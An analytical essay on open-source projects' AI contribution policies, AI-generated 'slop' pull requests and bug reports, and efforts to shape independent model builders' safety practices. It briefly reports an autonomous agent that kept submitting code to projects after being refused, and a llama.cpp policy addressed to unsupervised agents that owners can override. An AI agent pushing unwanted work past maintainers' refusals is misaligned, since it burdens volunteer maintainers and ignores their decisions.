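Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found AI policies for contributors in 245, or about 12%. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281.

| What a contributor uses AI for | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
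|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and discussion | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Reports of bugs and security flaws | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Most of these projects accept AI-written code but expect a person to vouch for it. Two-thirds of the policies require contributors to take steps such as reviewing, testing and explaining the code, and 43.4% make a human responsible for it. The social network Mastodon, for example, holds the human contributor solely responsible. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) earlier found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI, compared with 83.3% in this sample. The samples differ, so the increase may not be real, but the comparison gives no sign that projects are becoming stricter overall.

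Nearly half the policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests when it suspects undisclosed use. The projects disagree about the form disclosure should take, so a contributor who follows one project's rule can break another's. RustPython asks contributors to name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents often add, while requests, a Python library, tells them to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author.

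Stricter measures are less common. Hora and colleagues found 26 policies that ban autonomous agents and three projects that had stopped accepting outside pull requests. One of the three, PocketBase, closed them temporarily because of AI spam and asked outsiders to post a link to their own fork instead. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires someone to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. It also blocks people who have submitted bad AI work from contributing again and publishes a list of them that other projects can consult. The programming language Zig bans AI-written text as well as code.

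Some projects address the agent directly. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models at home, instructs any unsupervised agent that reads it to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. The instruction takes only a paragraph, and it could work even when the owner isn't paying attention, because agents often read a project's instructions before they start. An owner can get around it by telling the agent to ignore the paragraph.

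Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now combines several of these rules. Contributors may use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their comments. They may not use AI to solve a problem they could not have solved themselves, or let an agent open pull requests or post comments. The pull request form asks about AI use, and the maintainers close any AI-generated pull request for a beginners' task. If someone harms the project, the maintainers may also ban them or report them to GitHub.

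### curl and its bug bounty

Daniel Stenberg's project curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In a talk covered by LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg listed what he had tried. A form that asked whether people had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Curl ended the payments on 1 February 2026.

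Stenberg had removed the senders' incentive, which didn't require him to judge who had used AI. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), he reports that the worthless submissions had stopped. The project had returned in March to HackerOne, a site for handling vulnerability reports, and was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them still involved AI, but 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of worthless ones.

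Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement in quality. When Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same trend. Those projects can't all have just cancelled a bounty, so better AI tools are the more likely cause.

Maintainers also can't safely refuse the better reports. A project can turn down a change that makes a chart faster without harming anyone, but if it ignores a genuine security flaw, its users stay exposed. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* therefore rejects the advice to disregard anything made with AI. He was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had become concerned about his working hours. He wanted companies that use curl to pay for more developers.

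### GitHub's limits on pull requests

In February 2026 GitHub introduced settings that let a project turn off pull requests. On 17 June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once (GitHub, 2026). Someone who reaches the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August GitHub extended the cap so that an organisation can apply one limit to all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

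GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by a person's agent count towards that person's limit. The agent's owner then has to choose which of its changes to submit, which moves some of the work from the maintainer back to the owner. Merged pull requests across the site had risen from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to over 90 million. Makers of agents also wanted help. An AutoGPT maintainer welcomed the cap, and an OpenClaw maintainer said his project had had to build its own bots to fight spam.

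The company concedes that a cap in each project doesn't stop someone from submitting requests to hundreds of projects, and it is looking into site-wide controls. It cites maintainers' testimony that the limits help but provides no before-and-after counts.

### Whether submissions have fallen

Counts of rejected work rose between January and May 2026, then levelled off. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels marked them as "slop" (worthless AI output) or something similar. They found 1,786 by the end of July 2026, in only 76 projects. The monthly number was 62 in January, 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July.

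GitHub introduced its cap in mid-June, so it had little time to affect the figures, and nobody knows how many of the 76 projects turned it on. The rise also partly reflects the growing popularity of the word "slop", and two projects account for 42% of the cases. Many other projects may reject slop requests without labelling them. The study therefore gives a minimum for the amount of slop and cannot show whether a policy reduced it. Hora and colleagues also leave open whether the countermeasures work.

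Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests, compared with about 85% of pull requests in a study from before AI coding tools. Half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six hours. Only 13.9% of their authors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% disclosed it when asked. Some of the projects may not have required disclosure, and people who disclose may be less likely to have their requests flagged, but the low rate is consistent with what happened to curl's form.

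Limits on repeat offenders, such as a cap on open requests or a ban after the first offence, would also have missed many of these requests. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had opened just one.

### Honest beginners and anonymous owners

Rathbun was easy to recognise, but an owner who wants to hide an agent can give it an ordinary name and profile, so maintainers have to guess. In the cases Raskin and colleagues examined, 117 decisions by maintainers and 54 by bots rested on little more than the request looking AI-generated. In another 439 cases, the maintainer gave no reason. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, but this is weak evidence that the guesses were right, because a beginner whose own work is labelled AI-generated may leave without protesting.

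Newcomers attract particular suspicion. One bot lists a recently created GitHub account as a reason to flag a pull request, and the type-checking tool mypy closes requests from newcomers that are mostly AI-written. GitHub plans to automatically exempt people who have an older account or an earlier merged request, but a genuine beginner has neither. Requiring contributors to be vouched for is also hardest on people who know nobody in the project. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, as Raskin and colleagues summarise it, found that one-time contributors' success rate fell relative to other people's across 294 projects. Their work may have got worse, or maintainers may have become less willing to trust it.

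*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) also gives examples that make the suspicion understandable. Maintainers described screenshots of features that did not exist, and a made-up bug report followed by a "fix" that deleted large blocks of working code. Volunteers who have to check such submissions have less time for the beginners they would like to teach.

An anonymous owner, by contrast, loses very little when a project refuses an agent. Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects after Matplotlib turned it away. It stopped only after the incident had drawn publicity and Shambaugh had asked the owner to shut it down. Shambaugh had found clues to the owner's location but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. He has called for rules that would identify agents, make their owners traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this. To trace owners reliably, a site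 such as GitHub would probably have to check who is behind each account, which would also end anonymity for people who write their own code.

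## Measured attempts to reach independent developers

A maintainer can turn away a hobbyist's agent only after it has submitted something. Influencing builders earlier requires reaching them through the sites they upload to, the courses they take or the people they trust. These attempts can change what builders know, what they write about their models, or what they do. Most available figures concern what builders write, because this writing is public and a program can count it.

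### What uploaders write about risk

A model card is the page of text that describes a model on Hugging Face. The site supplies a template with headings such as training, intended uses and limitations, but uploaders don't have to fill it in.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories from October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% described training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations, and that share was falling. Of the sections on intended use, 8.1% mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses.

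*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched 461,181 model cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. It found such sections in 64,116 cards, but 52,983 of these still had the template's placeholder text asking for the information. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named an actual risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted cards again in September 2026 but did not look for risk sections.

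| Date of data | Study | Models | Models with a card | Cards with a section on risks or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Liang and colleagues | 74,970 | 42.8% | 17.4% |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | 765,973 | 60% | 14% |
| 2025 | Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 67% | Not counted |
| September 2026 | Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | 3.03 million | 66.4% | Not counted |

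Model cards became more common until about 2025 and have since levelled off. Part of the rise is probably due to software. Laufer and colleagues found that models derived from another model almost always had a card, and they suspect that fine-tuning programs write many of these.

Copying is also common. The 64,116 risk sections contained only 2,672 different texts. A copied section can still be accurate, since a compressed model has much the same faults as the original. It becomes misleading when someone removes a model's refusals but keeps the original maker's description of its safeguards. Developers mostly named technical risks, such as bias, and wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in reports of real incidents.

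Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) studied what developers write about ethics in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. They started with 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and kept 265 after discarding irrelevant and repeated ones. Because they removed duplicates, the 11% that remained does not measure how often developers discuss ethics. Their manual checks suggest that about 22% of the popular Hugging Face model cards in the sample did so. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a similar figure from an earlier count, in which 18% of 159,000 models reported information about bias. The statements in the 265 documents mostly described how a model might misbehave or which uses its maker did not want, and few suggested a specific remedy.

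Uploaders who want an audience have some reason to write a longer model card, but not necessarily one about risk. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular four-fifths. The popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. The comparison covered 31 features, none of which concerned risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counted safety-related terms in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models and found no meaningful relationship with downloads. About three-quarters of these models had some safety information, but the amount depended mainly on the developer. Many of the models came from large companies, so that share is a poor guide to what hobbyists write.

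The threat of fines has produced little visible response so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 1,394 of 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and apps mentioned the Act in September, or about one in 3,000. They left out cards that were not in English. Most hobbyists who alter a model are not providers under the Act, so many of them had no reason to mention it. Of the mentions in model cards, 94% claimed compliance or assigned responsibility, often to the user. These statements were usually a sentence or a paragraph long.

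### An experiment with model cards

Of these studies, only the one by Liang and colleagues included an experiment with a control group. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were very short or missing. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

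The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control models showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control models too. Together, the two results are weak evidence that a good card attracts users.

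Even a clear result would only show how people who download models behave. It wouldn't show how uploaders behave, because someone else wrote their model cards. Uploaders who learned that cards bring downloads might write more of them, but when a model is dangerous, a safety norm should lead to fewer downloads.

Each card took about 40 minutes to write. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about 340 years to write cards for the million models that still lack one. Software could reduce the work. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that suggests a model's specific risks, examples of real incidents, and ways to prevent them. In user studies, the tool helped developers, designers and media professionals identify risks and think of remedies. The studies did not follow participants to see whether they released anything differently.

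### Requirements and defaults

Hugging Face already requires a card for Spaces, its hosted apps. A Space won't work without settings stored in its card, and 99.5% of Spaces have a card, compared with 66.4% of models. This comparison isn't controlled, because people who make apps may differ from people who upload models. The percentages also measure only whether a card exists. Such a requirement can make people supply settings, but it could just as easily lead them to paste in a meaningless paragraph about risk.

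Software can add information to a model card without any effort from the uploader. In the 2022 data, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had apparently written 542 of them. The share of cards with this section was rising while the share with a section on limitations fell. But a program can estimate a training run's carbon emissions much more easily than it can work out how somebody might misuse the model.

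The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from GitHub's login rules. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to take over an account. In March 2023, GitHub began requiring it for selected groups of code contributors. GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication* explains that those selected received an email, saw banners on the site and had 45 days to enrol.

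Nearly 95% of the contributors whom GitHub required to turn on two-factor authentication in 2023 did so, according to its report *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54%. Requests for help with two-factor login fell by a third, which GitHub attributes to careful design and testing beforehand.

GitHub had no control group, and it started with the people whose accounts mattered most to other software. They had a lot to lose if they were locked out, and some would have enrolled anyway. Still, such a high rate within a year is hard to explain without the requirement, and those who enrolled must include many people who had ignored years of advice about passwords. Surveys of developers add little. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes two studies. The researchers concede that the first did not reach a representative sample of GitHub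 users, and the second asked what people thought of GitHub's plan, not what they did.

A norm about what people release is unlikely to get 95% compliance. Setting up a second login step takes a few minutes and protects the person who does it, and GitHub can check automatically that they have. Other major sites, including the Python package registry PyPI, introduced similar requirements, so developers would have gained little by moving. By contrast, a hobbyist who has to restrict access to an uncensored model loses part of the audience and can upload the model to a site without the rule. GitHub's result shows that a requirement can reach people who don't read advice, but it doesn't show that they will accept a requirement they dislike.

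### Courses, hackathons and videos

Open courses, hackathons and videos on AI safety depend on people choosing to take part. Organisers can measure their reach by counting enrolments, entries and views, but they can't tell from a view whether the viewer builds anything, or from a good hackathon project whether its maker will be careful with the next one.

Surveys of participants can easily exaggerate the effect of outreach. Suppose 1,000 builders enrol in a course, 400 finish it and 200 of those answer a closing questionnaire. If 160 say they will now test models for dangerous uses before release, the organiser can truthfully report 80% of respondents. That is only 16% of those who enrolled, and some of the 160 probably tested their models already. People who think safety is a pretext for censorship are unlikely to have enrolled, much as the SL4 list mainly reached people who wanted to discuss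 superintelligence.

A course with more applicants than places could largely solve this problem by choosing its students by lottery. The organiser would then compare the later public releases of everyone offered a place, including people who never finished the course, with the releases of everyone turned away. Everyone in both groups would have wanted to attend, so a difference would probably be due to the course. The result would still hold only for people who apply to such courses. That may be enough if the applicants include forum moderators or people who maintain popular tools, because others copy what they do.

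### What builders say they trust

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software, in April and May 2026. It found 90,351 accounts that had published a language model, but could get public email addresses for only 5,981 of them. Of the 697 publishers invited, 7% replied. Recently active publishers were more than twice as likely to reply as those chosen at random from all past contributors.

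More than half of the publishers who responded described themselves as researchers, so the respondents were not all hobbyists. People who hide their identity matter most for many of the disputed norms, but they were very unlikely to have been invited. The survey is therefore better evidence about the habits of fairly open and active publishers than about independent builders in general.

Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Among those who answered a question about obstacles, 64% said time pressure often or always got in the way, and 38% said the same of the difficulty of recording every technical detail. Only 15% often or always felt that documentation was unnecessary. If these answers are honest, a tool that saves time would improve documentation more than a lecture on its importance.

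When publishers checked what a model was based on, they mostly relied on information supplied with it. Sixty percent used the site's tags and cards, 56% used academic publications and 48% went by the reputation of the organisation behind the model. Only 24% inspected the model itself. Few had ever traced a model further back than its immediate parent, so someone who starts from a copy of a copy may never see a warning on the original.

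Likes and other signs of popularity ranked last among the factors people considered when choosing a model, with 2% of publishers and 8% of users calling them critical. These figures may understate the influence of popularity, because Hugging Face lets visitors sort models by likes and downloads, and people may not notice how much that order affects which models they consider.

The survey also asked people to pick their main concerns about reusing models. Publishers most often chose hidden bias, contaminated training data and performance that fell short of the maker's claims. Every option concerned a problem for the person reusing the model or a fault in the model, and none mentioned how strangers might misuse it after release, so the answers can't show whether publishers feel responsible for misuse. The answers are also weak evidence about people who write skills for agents, because the questions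 were about models.

### Amateur biology

Amateur biologists work outside universities and companies, and their organisers tried early on to give them shared safety norms. In *Safety*, the network DIYbio.org says it wanted to help create frameworks for good practice "in advance of widespread activity". The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded its work with the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington.

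In May 2011, delegates from five European countries met in London to draft a code of ethics. North American groups drafted another in San Francisco that July. The organisers called the codes aspirational. Nobody has formally revised either since, according to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*, which invites readers to adapt them.

US authorities also tried to reach amateur biologists. NSABB (2011), the government's advisory board on biosecurity, used interviews to develop strategies for doing so. In 2012, the FBI held a three-day meeting with amateur biologists in Walnut Creek, California. Scroggins, in his critical account *DIYbio and the “New FBI”*, recalls agents assuring the audience that they worked for the "new FBI", not the "old FBI", and warns that such efforts can have unintended consequences. Bobe (2013), in *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics*, passed on a researcher's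 warning that undue limits could drive an open community underground.

The main published figures describe the hobbyists and don't measure the effect of these efforts. In 2013, the Wilson Center reported the first survey of amateur biologists in the Synthetic Biology Project's *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*. Its press release, *First-ever survey of Do-It-Yourself Biology community challenges myths* (2013), said that 92% of amateur biologists worked in group spaces, contrary to the image of a loner in a basement. But Vice's *For the Most Part DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics* reports that the 359 respondents came from DIYbio.org and other community message boards, so people who worked alone would have been less likely to see the survey. The lead author had also founded one of the shared laboratories.

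DIYbio.org opened a free question service, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, in January 2013. Anyone could submit a question, and a panel of volunteer professionals published an answer. In *Ask a Biosafety Expert* (2014), a mailing-list exchange, DIYbio.org co-founder Jason Bobe reported that the panel had grown from three experts to 14 and had answered six questions in recent weeks. The service stopped taking questions after several years. According to a closing notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, some questions were hard to answer because the experts knew little about the person's workspace. The six answers show that the service delivered some knowledge, but not whether anyone worked more safely afterwards.

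*Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used interviews and observation to study how people outside institutions dealt with safety during the pandemic. These methods can show how people reason about risk, but they can't isolate the effect of a code written nine years earlier. No controlled comparison shows that the codes, the question service or the meetings with officials changed amateur biologists' conduct.

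Even good evidence from biology would not transfer easily to AI, because many amateur biologists need a laboratory that someone else runs. BioCurious, a shared laboratory in Silicon Valley, requires safety training for everyone who works with biological material. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, its safety committee can reject experiments with organisms not on an approved list. *DIY biology a risk in the making* cites a directory of 64 community laboratories, so an organiser could contact all of them in a week. The 90,351 accounts that had published language models have no equivalent to these laboratories, and most of the work happens on private or rented computers.

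Biologists also have to buy materials. Major suppliers of synthetic DNA have agreed to ship only to business addresses, but *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* reports that experimenters say suppliers don't check whether the business exists. That is a weak barrier, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded model doesn't have to go through a supplier at all. Biology also takes practical skill that people learn slowly, while someone who downloads an altered model benefits from its maker's skill immediately.

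### A study that a model hub could run

Hugging Face could compare advice with a changed default without relying on volunteers. It could randomly divide accounts that have already published uncensored models into three groups. The first group would see the usual upload page. The second would also see a short message recommending gating and explaining why. The third would have every new upload gated by default but could turn the gate off with one click.

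If the site selected accounts by their past uploads, people couldn't leave the study by dropping "uncensored" from a model's name. Each account would need to stay in one group, because an uploader who saw the message once might remember it next time. Since a few accounts supply most downloads, the site should also divide the accounts with the most downloads evenly among the groups.

The main outcome would be whether an account's first new model was still gated after 30 days, which is a measure of conduct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, each group would need about

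*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

accounts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of accounts with a gated model in the two groups being compared. If 5% of uploaders normally used a gate and the message raised this to 10%, the formula gives about 430 accounts per group, or 1,300 in total. Sokhansanj's census found 1,303 accounts with altered models in 2025. Not all of them would upload again soon, but their number has probably grown, so the study looks feasible if it runs for long enough.

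A gate left on may keep almost no one out if the uploader approves every request automatically. Hugging Face should also count downloads and refused requests, and search its own site and other hosts for ungated copies by file hash, name and description. If ungated copies appeared more often in the third group than in the first, the default would have shifted some sharing to ungated copies. Because the uploaders would not have volunteered, the company should have an ethics board review the plan and should publish the results whatever they are.
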